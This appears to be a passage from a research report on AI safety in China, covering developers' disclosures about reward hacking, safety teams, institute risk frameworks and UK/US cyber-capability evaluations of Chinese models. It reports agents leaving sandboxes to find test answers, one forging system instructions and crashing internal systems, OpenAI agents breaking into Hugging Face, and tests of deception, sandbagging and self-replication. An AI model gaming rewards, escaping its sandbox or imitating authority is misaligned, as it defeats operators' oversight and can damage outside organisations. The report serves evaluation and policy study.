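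In a general document about how it trains its models, DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to deal with problems in its data. It also admits that it can't fully prevent its models from giving false information. Arab48 points out that describing such policies is different from publishing a test result for a specific model. The document doesn't show which tests DeepSeek ran on V3.2 or whether the model passed them.

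### Reward hacking

The Chinese developers' technical papers contain more about reward hacking, a problem that arises during training when a model scores well on a task or test by a route its designers did not intend. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets again and again, and it outscored human players without ever finishing the race.

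Developers now train agents on much more complicated tasks, but the problem is the same. Suppose a developer wants an agent to repair faulty software. Engineers can't read every attempt, so a program runs automatic checks and rewards the agent when they pass. The agent gets the reward if it repairs the fault, but also if it finds somebody else's answer or gets the checks to pass while the fault is still there. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward, so it may learn to cheat.

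In *No silver bullet*, a June 2026 paper about how to reward coding agents reliably, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but an inevitable result of training a model for a long time towards an imperfect objective. Developers can close each loophole they find, and a better reward should leave fewer of them, but a more capable agent will search more thoroughly for the ones that remain. If the team is right, developers shouldn't rely on training alone to produce an honest agent. They also need a secure sandbox and people who watch what happens inside it.

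Reward hacking can have consequences outside a laboratory. Colville recounts that OpenAI identified it as a primary reason its agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were trying to complete a test, and no human attacker had told them to break into another company.

### What developers report about their agents

Colville compared what several Chinese developers had disclosed about their agents in 2026 and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek reported that an agent had used its network access to look for answers outside the test environment and had reached a website even though the company had closed other routes to it. The agent also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. These details help explain why Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has warned in print about "untrustworthy"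 agents.

This behaviour is more worrying than the boat in the lagoon, because the agent got around a restriction and imitated an authority. The agent was apparently looking for a better score, and its behaviour doesn't show that it wanted to escape human control. Such behaviour could still do serious damage without any aim beyond the score. An operator who relies on system instructions to limit an agent would also have a problem if the agent could forge them convincingly.

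Z.ai and Xiaomi reported milder versions of the same behavior, in which agents used the network access they had to look for answers elsewhere. Xiaomi's disclosure is useful because neither SemiAnalysis nor the Future of Life Institute covered the company.

In late September 2026, Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, published a comparison of how inclined Qwen3.8 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai were to try to leave their sandboxes to find answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined, and Qwen3.8 also made attempts. Alibaba competes with Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful, although the researchers did publish an unwelcome result about their own model. They did not measure whether any of the attempts succeeded, so the model most inclined to try may not be the most dangerous.

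The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had already credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about such tendencies. This paper and *No silver bullet* are useful safety research, but the company still has no safety framework.

Moonshot disclosed less. It said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during early training because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". According to Colville, it did not mention the model's tendency to leave its sandbox in search of answers, which an American start-up observed in August. MiniMax was the most opaque of the developers he looked at. In blog posts about M2 and M3, it wrote candidly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in the creation of realistic chatbots, but it did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes. The agents may not have tried, MiniMax may not have looked, or it may have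 chosen not to publish what it found.

None of these developers reported that an agent had broken through a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident at another organisation. Colville adds that no outside evaluator had produced evidence of this either. That is somewhat reassuring, but "properly secured" is an important qualification. OpenAI's agents first got out through an internal tool that had permission to use the internet, which resembles the misuse of existing network access that the Chinese developers describe. The Chinese agents may have done less damage because they were less capable, or because what they could reach happened to be less sensitive.

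DeepSeek looks worse than MiniMax in this comparison mainly because it published more, so ranking these companies' models by how much bad behaviour each company admits would also be a mistake. If customers and journalists punish the companies that disclose the most, the others will have a reason to keep quiet.

### Safety teams

Chinese AI developers have usually treated safety and alignment as part of company-wide compliance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. Alignment means getting a model to act in line with human intentions and safety limits. Alibaba divides the work between its Qwen team, which handles the models themselves, and the wider company's security team.

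In October 2026, Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, announced in an internal email that it would set up a separate department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin heads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. The existing Responsible AI team is moving into the department, along with some of the staff who work on chat models. The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, build safety tests and protective systems, and monitor risks. It will also work to prevent advanced models from contributing to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

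The Paper, a state-backed Chinese news outlet, called Seed the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate department of this kind. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai and Alibaba have safety teams, which is consistent with that claim because a team can sit inside another department. The reporting line could matter in practice because people inside the laboratory can change how a model is trained, while a compliance office often sees it when it is nearly finished.

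ByteDance plans to hire ten safety researchers at first, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* quotes the company's promise of long-term investment and lists planned research, including automated tests for weaknesses, tools for monitoring and explaining a model's behaviour, and test environments for agents. ByteDance also says it will seek independent testing. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that the department is to get computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build frontier models. If ByteDance keeps this promise, its safety researchers won't face the chip shortage that other Chinese developers complain about.

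Seed gives a commercial reason for the department, saying that safety and alignment have become core capabilities that determine whether a company can deploy its models on a large scale. This makes sense for agents, since few businesses would let one into their network if it might crash their systems or forge instructions. Customers have much less reason to pay for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen, so the work on weapons is probably the better sign that ByteDance is concerned about catastrophic risk and not only about selling agents. The department is too new to judge, and its effectiveness will depend largely on whether it can delay a model that fails its tests.

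### Who learns about a serious incident

Companies choose when to publish technical papers, so the papers are a poor way to learn about an emergency. China's 2025 National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures require organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities but, as Colville explains, do not require anyone to tell the public. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into another company, the government should hear about it, but foreign researchers and people who had downloaded the same model might not.

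US law does not guarantee public disclosure either. The country has no comprehensive federal requirement, although California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that are in force or soon will be. OpenAI and Anthropic have still published accounts of several incidents involving their agents.

The two countries may differ more in how news gets out when a company would rather keep quiet. The public first learned about the July break-in from Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI published its account later. Colville thinks both the developer and the victim would be less likely to speak publicly in China, where information about emergencies has become scarcer under Xi Jinping. Employees are another possible source, but of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even when a company wants to be open,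 the state may control how it discloses problems. Z.ai, for example, took down its public list of software flaws and now plans to publish through state databases.

Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, makes a similar prediction. Citing China's handling of Covid-19, it suggests that Beijing would withhold information after a major AI incident. One precedent from public health is limited evidence, and at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, has published embarrassing details about its agents. But those details concerned DeepSeek's own systems, and a break-in at another organisation would be much more sensitive.

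An attack would be harder to keep secret if the victim were abroad, since a foreign company could announce it, as Hugging Face did. The company might still struggle to work out who was responsible, especially if the agent ran on a downloaded copy of the model, because the model's developer would have no logs of what the agent did.

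## Safety testing by Chinese institutes

Chinese research institutes have tested AI models for several dangers that the companies rarely report on, including help with biological weapons and loss of control. None of these institutes is known to have the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### Who does the testing

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that tests Chinese and foreign models. It wrote its main safety framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that calls itself an independent social enterprise and has no official authority. Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that helps policymakers, researchers and developers compare models from different companies.

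CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests models in cooperation with companies. In 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. A company can presumably decline to register, but anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the company's permission.

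The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is closer to a university department. Its researchers built *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that covers 94 dimensions of risk. Most of these researchers also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA, the association that represents China abroad, mainly to gain a place in global discussions. It also judged that Chinese leaders' immediate priority at home was to promote AI for economic growth.

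The institutes have more influence over technical standards than over individual releases. In March 2026 TC260, the body that writes China's main AI safety standards and its national AI Safety Governance Framework, set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs it, and one of the vice-chairs comes from CAICT, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But the priorities TC260 published a few days later covered topics such as agents, human-like chat services and data protection, and none mentioned biological weapons or loss of control.

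Legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess open-source models or track their spread. They want a permanent centre to bring together industry, safety experts and regulators. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the central government explicit legal authority to suspend AI projects that pose extreme risks. These proposals suggest that no existing institute can do this job.

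### The framework of July 2025

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, alongside the World AI Conference. It is the kind of document the Seoul signatories had promised to write, though neither Shanghai AI Lab nor Concordia is a commercial AI developer.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report accompanying the lab's framework, describes a method that starts with three questions about a possible disaster. For an attack on a power grid, for example, the researchers ask where and under what controls the model is running (the "deployment environment"), who or what might start the attack (the "threat source"), and what the model must be able to do for the attack to work (the "enabling capability"). The threat source could be a criminal group, a careless operator, or the model itself.

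The answers help the researchers draw two lines for each risk. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate, such as a successful attack on the power grid. A yellow line gives early warning by marking a specific scenario that could lead to that outcome.

A model that has crossed neither line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it as usual while continuing to monitor it. Once a model crosses a yellow line, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it and how. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. But Shanghai AI Lab can't impose these rules on DeepSeek or Alibaba, so they only have an effect if companies choose to follow them.

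### What the accompanying tests found

The researchers tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the others from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen were open-weight.

| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; analysing a flaw and writing a working attack | All green |
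| Biological and chemical | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge and willingness to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | All green |
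| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical result is the least certain. A model that can spot mistakes in a laboratory procedure might help a novice, but a good score on such a test doesn't prove that the novice would succeed. Shanghai AI Lab said it would need to study in more detail how an attacker might proceed before making stronger claims.

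The researchers also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, although the results for cyber offence were green.

These tests could not have prevented a dangerous release, because the researchers chose models that were already available. If DeepSeek's R1 had crossed a red line, people would already have had copies. The researchers also tested no models from Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax.

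In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published an updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It uses harder cyber scenarios, examines how agents can develop in harmful ways when they expand their own memory and tools, and proposes and tests ways to reduce the risks. The update covers only five areas and leaves out biological and chemical risk, so it does not resolve the main uncertainty from 2025.

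Shanghai AI Lab also worked with two academic partners on PACEbench, a set of more realistic hacking tests. According to Concordia AI, seven leading models completed some simple tasks involving a single flaw, did much worse against several machines at once, and never got past real defences such as website firewalls. The researchers concluded in late 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the conclusion no longer holds for the strongest American models.

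### Whether companies have adopted the framework

No commercial developer is publicly known to have adopted the Shanghai framework, though Z.ai has come closest. In November 2026, three contributors from Z.ai and five from Concordia published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a companion document for open-weight models. The companion document takes its red and yellow lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, released in July 2026, but changes how developers should apply them.

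The main change Tse and colleagues propose is that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't block suspicious users. They also want developers to assess the most dangerous thing a well-equipped group could get the model to do after retraining it, even if the released version would refuse.

They add a fourth question, about how well society could withstand the harm. For instance, a model with some biological knowledge would be less dangerous to release if companies that make DNA to order reliably screened their customers' requests. Whether a model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year.

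The zones then lead to different decisions about the weights:

| Zone | What the developer should do with the weights |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish them, with documentation and a way for people to report problems |
| Yellow | Release them in stages, restrict who can download them, or offer only hosted access for now |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

If somebody discovered only after a model's publication that it belongs in the red zone, hosting sites, companies that use the model and other outsiders would have to limit the damage.

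This is more specific than anything on open release in the Chinese industry's commitments. However, the authors recommend an overall judgment about the four questions instead of a separate test for each. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both say they had followed the framework.

The authors also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, since a developer can at least try to switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's.

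The document gives recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them. It does cite GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published after selected security partners had tested the model. Z.ai may also find the framework more embarrassing to ignore later because it helped write it.

### How Concordia measures risk

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability score reflects how well the model does on tasks that could be useful for causing harm, such as exploiting a software flaw. The safety score reflects factors such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks and how honest it is. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which rates a capable model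 with weak safeguards as riskier than an equally capable model with strong ones.

An imaginary model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety in the biological area, while model B scores 70 and 60. A is riskier on any sensible formula because it is more capable and refuses less often. Model C scores 85 and 90. It is more capable than A but also much safer, so whether its index is higher or lower than A's depends on how the formula weights the two scores.

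Concordia also identifies what it calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier", the group of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. A and C are on this frontier, but B is not, because A is more capable and less safe than B. The most capable model is always on the frontier, however good its safeguards are. Concordia found that most models on the frontier are reasoning models, which are there partly because they are more capable. More worryingly, their safety scores were about the same as those of other models, so their safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

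The platform's first report covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in the third quarter of 2025. Concordia summarised it in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The highest risk index had risen over a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

The indices differed widely between companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in all four areas. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they work on them. The indices of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply for biological risks, and those of xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control.

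The individual test results are easier to interpret than the indices. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. On one set of harmful biological questions, 15% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the time, and 35% refused less than a fifth of the time. On another set, 40% refused more than four-fifths of the time. Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions, so a small change in an index may not mean much.

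The score for loss of control has a weaker basis. Concordia uses an honesty test as an early warning because a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities and intentions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100. But a model could answer questions honestly and still look for forbidden ways to complete a task, as DeepSeek's agent did when it searched for answers outside its test environment.

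Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026, which AI Safety in China announced in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This may be because developers know how to train a model to refuse a question about nerve gas, and regulators already require them to test other kinds of refusals, while it is much less clear how to train a model to be trustworthy when it works alone for hours.

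On 19 July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform, with an update reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is consistent with the earlier finding if the models' capabilities grew faster than their safeguards improved. But changing the index can also change the scores, so the new figures are comparable with those from 2025 only if Concordia scored the old and new models in the same way. Crossing a threshold on the index is also different from crossing a red line in the Shanghai framework, which describes an unacceptable outcome.

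The index has a further problem with open-weight models, because people can retrain them to stop refusing. Retraining model A this way might cut its safety score from 50 to nearly zero while its capability score stayed at 80. Assessments of the risk from a determined attacker should therefore give more weight to the capability score, as Concordia's framework with Z.ai also recommends.

### CAICT's tests and their anonymous results

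CAICT has kept up its testing for longer than most other Chinese organisations. In 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked three Chinese safety benchmarks, including CAICT's, and found that the other two had not been updated since January 2024 or earlier. One of those two was a test of values that Shanghai AI Lab developed with Fudan University.

The benchmark CAICT launched in April 2024 included questions that tested models for a desire for power or hostility to humanity. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of models that write code.

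CAICT's tests of coding models produced some of the most worrying results from any Chinese institute. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 open models, nine of them from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Z.ai's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It published the full results that November.

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
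| High risk | 2 |

The ratings combine the risk that a model writes faulty code with the risk that someone uses it to write malware, so a poor rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model is useful to criminals. On malicious use, Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

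These results are consistent with the PACEbench findings from the same year, because writing malware is one step in an attack, and an attacker still has to get it past the victim's defences. But a model that writes malware for someone with no training removes one of the reasons most people can't carry out an attack.

In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which adds tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of the year covered agents that run on personal devices. AI Safety in China reports that these agents rarely produced harmful content but that many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The test categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

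CAICT usually doesn't say which model got which result. ChinAI gives the example of an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. One exception, a joint test with the payments company Ant Group, found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories of content.

Eleven of the 15 coding models were medium or high risk, and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek or Z.ai, so at least five of the eleven must have been Qwen models. The totals don't show how the other two companies' models were rated. All four of Z.ai's GLM models could have been in the two safest groups, or none of them, and DeepSeek's two models could have had the best ratings or the worst.

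Anonymity probably helps CAICT get companies to take part, since they can learn about their weaknesses without giving their rivals an advantage. But customers can't avoid the two high-risk models, other researchers can't check the ratings, and a company with bad results faces little public pressure to improve. CAICT could publish the names after giving each developer a few months to fix the problems, as security researchers often do with software flaws. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded a faulty version need to know they have a reason to replace it.

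## What foreign evaluators found in Chinese models

CAICT usually withholds the names of the models it rates, but foreign evaluators generally publish them. Much of the most detailed work comes from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 they found that the best Chinese open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed US models, depending on the tasks. They also found that the Chinese models' safeguards did little to stop people from using the models for hacking.

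### The UK's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models released earlier. AISI concluded that the two trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

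The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February 2026. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

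AISI also tested the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

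On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models, a longer lag than the range of four to seven months suggests. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks even when it was new.

The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in its tests of GLM-5.2. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in about the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks. It often surveyed the target or completed an early break-in, then failed to complete the remaining steps.

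It isn't clear why GLM-5.2 stalls. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or may have the skill but fail to follow a long plan. An expert criminal could make up for the second weakness by doing the planning and giving the model one step at a time, but a novice probably couldn't. The short tasks may therefore be a better guide to how much the model would help an expert, and the ranges may be a better guide to how much it would help everyone else.

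The test ranges also have no defenders watching the network, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if the model succeeded occasionally, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

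AISI cautioned that its estimate covers only cyber capabilities and does not show how far Chinese models trail in biology or other areas. It also cautioned against treating the estimate as a forecast. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI did not claim to know whether open-weight models would match them as quickly.

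### How evaluators turn scores into months

The simplest method, which AISI used, is to find an older closed model that performed about as well as the new open-weight one and count the months between their releases. This works well when both models were run on the same tests, but evaluators often have results from different tests for different models.

CAISI gets around this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how it works. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task depends only on the difference between them:

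pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates θ and δ by finding the values that best fit all the known results. Because the estimates account for how hard each task is, they can place two models on the same scale even if the models were tested on partly different tasks. A model that solved half of a hard test ranks above one that solved half of an easy test. CAISI used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for its overall scale.

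CAISI's charts show capability in points, with every 400 points representing a tenfold increase in the odds of success. If one model has even odds of completing a task, a model 200 points higher would have odds of about 3 to 1, or a 76% success rate. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% success rate.

Once all the models are on one scale, researchers can plot capability against release date and draw a line through each country's record-setting models. A Chinese model's lag is its horizontal distance from the US line, which shows how much earlier US models reached the same level.

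The capability gap that a given lag in months represents therefore depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If they gain 50 points a month, a model six months behind trails by 300 points and would succeed about 15% of the time at a task the leaders solve half the time. If they gain 100 points a month, it trails by 600 points and would succeed about 3% of the time. So Chinese developers could keep the lag constant, or even shorten it, while the capability gap grows.

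By the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older, according to CAISI. But on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, which was only about two months older, scored 57%.

### Why the estimates differ

Most published estimates of the lag for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are between four and eight months. Where evaluators matched a model with an older one, the lag in this table is the time between the two releases.

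| Evaluator | Chinese model | Tasks | Closest US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
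| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | V4-Pro | All subjects | None given | About 8 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the general lag at about four months, which is shorter than CAISI's overall figure for either model.

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the variation. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders on short cyber tasks than on long attacks, and closer on cyber than on CAISI's mixture of subjects. A single capability score hides these differences because it ranks models as if the better one were better at everything. Even the US models don't have one clear order in CAISI's results, where GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 71% to 66% on a set of hacking puzzles but lost 41% to 57% on ExploitBench.

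Easy tests can hide the lag, because they can't show which model is more capable when both solve nearly every problem. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8, a newer and generally stronger model than Opus 4.6, scored 97.1%.

A model may also do well on a public test because its training data included the problems or similar ones. CAISI tries to control for this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points on PortBench, compared with 12 on a well-known public test of software repair. The gap may be wider just because PortBench is harder. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than even Opus 4.6, which fits poorly with Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability lies between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

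Refusals can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 paper on security agents, tested the public versions of many models on hard hacking challenges. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and so scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its runs and scored 9.4%, so it apparently solved everything it agreed to try. Judged only by their scores, these two models would seem to be among the least capable at hacking.

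CAISI therefore tests the capabilities of closed US models with their developers' outside filters switched off. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own rented servers, so Z.ai could not have changed the model during the tests. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Release dates are also an imperfect measure, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling access to it, and a developer of open-weight models may offer a hosted version before publishing the weights. For network defenders, the lag that matters is the time between when they can first use a closed model and when anyone can download an equally capable one.

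All of these evaluators have some stake in the debate. The Trump administration instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it found GLM-5.2 closer to the US leaders in cyber capabilities than in general capabilities, which is an unflattering result for the US, and AISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions from their own tests. The estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities is therefore probably the most reliable in the table.

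### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger Chinese models followed within weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
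|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76.2% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the institutes' own text. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, which gives the attacker control. K3 earned a third of the credit but never reached that final stage.

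K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts. The two best US models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But one success shows that the model can do it, and an attacker can try many times.

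The institutes said K3 was "significantly below" the leading models but did not estimate how many months behind it was. Any such estimate would be rough, because K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own measurements. This is more than twice the score the government institutes measured for GLM-5.2, which is only two months older, and close to the 57% CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

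Developers' own scores deserve some suspicion, and small changes in how a test is run can affect the result. CAISI published two slightly different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 21% and 24%. But Z.ai's score for Kimi K3, 32.2%, was almost exactly what the institutes had found, so Z.ai's scores are probably roughly comparable to theirs.

Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 and agreed that the model was dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that it could build complete, working attacks autonomously, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding supports its earlier decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities would soon spread. But the paper also cites a CAISI assessment from 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

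If GLM-5.3 roughly matches Mythos Preview, open-weight models took only four or five months to repeat the jump of April 2026. In July, AISI had been careful not to predict this. The leading US models had meanwhile improved further, so GLM-5.3 was still well behind the best of them on ExploitBench.

The gap looked smaller on ordinary work. The version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index then in use combined nine tests of economically useful tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on it, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company choosing a model for office work and a security agency watching for dangerous attacks could reasonably disagree about how far behind China is.

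Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.4, and the estimates from the summer may not apply to these newer models. For example, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, which could increase its lag on cyber tasks without affecting its other abilities.

### What the models refuse to do

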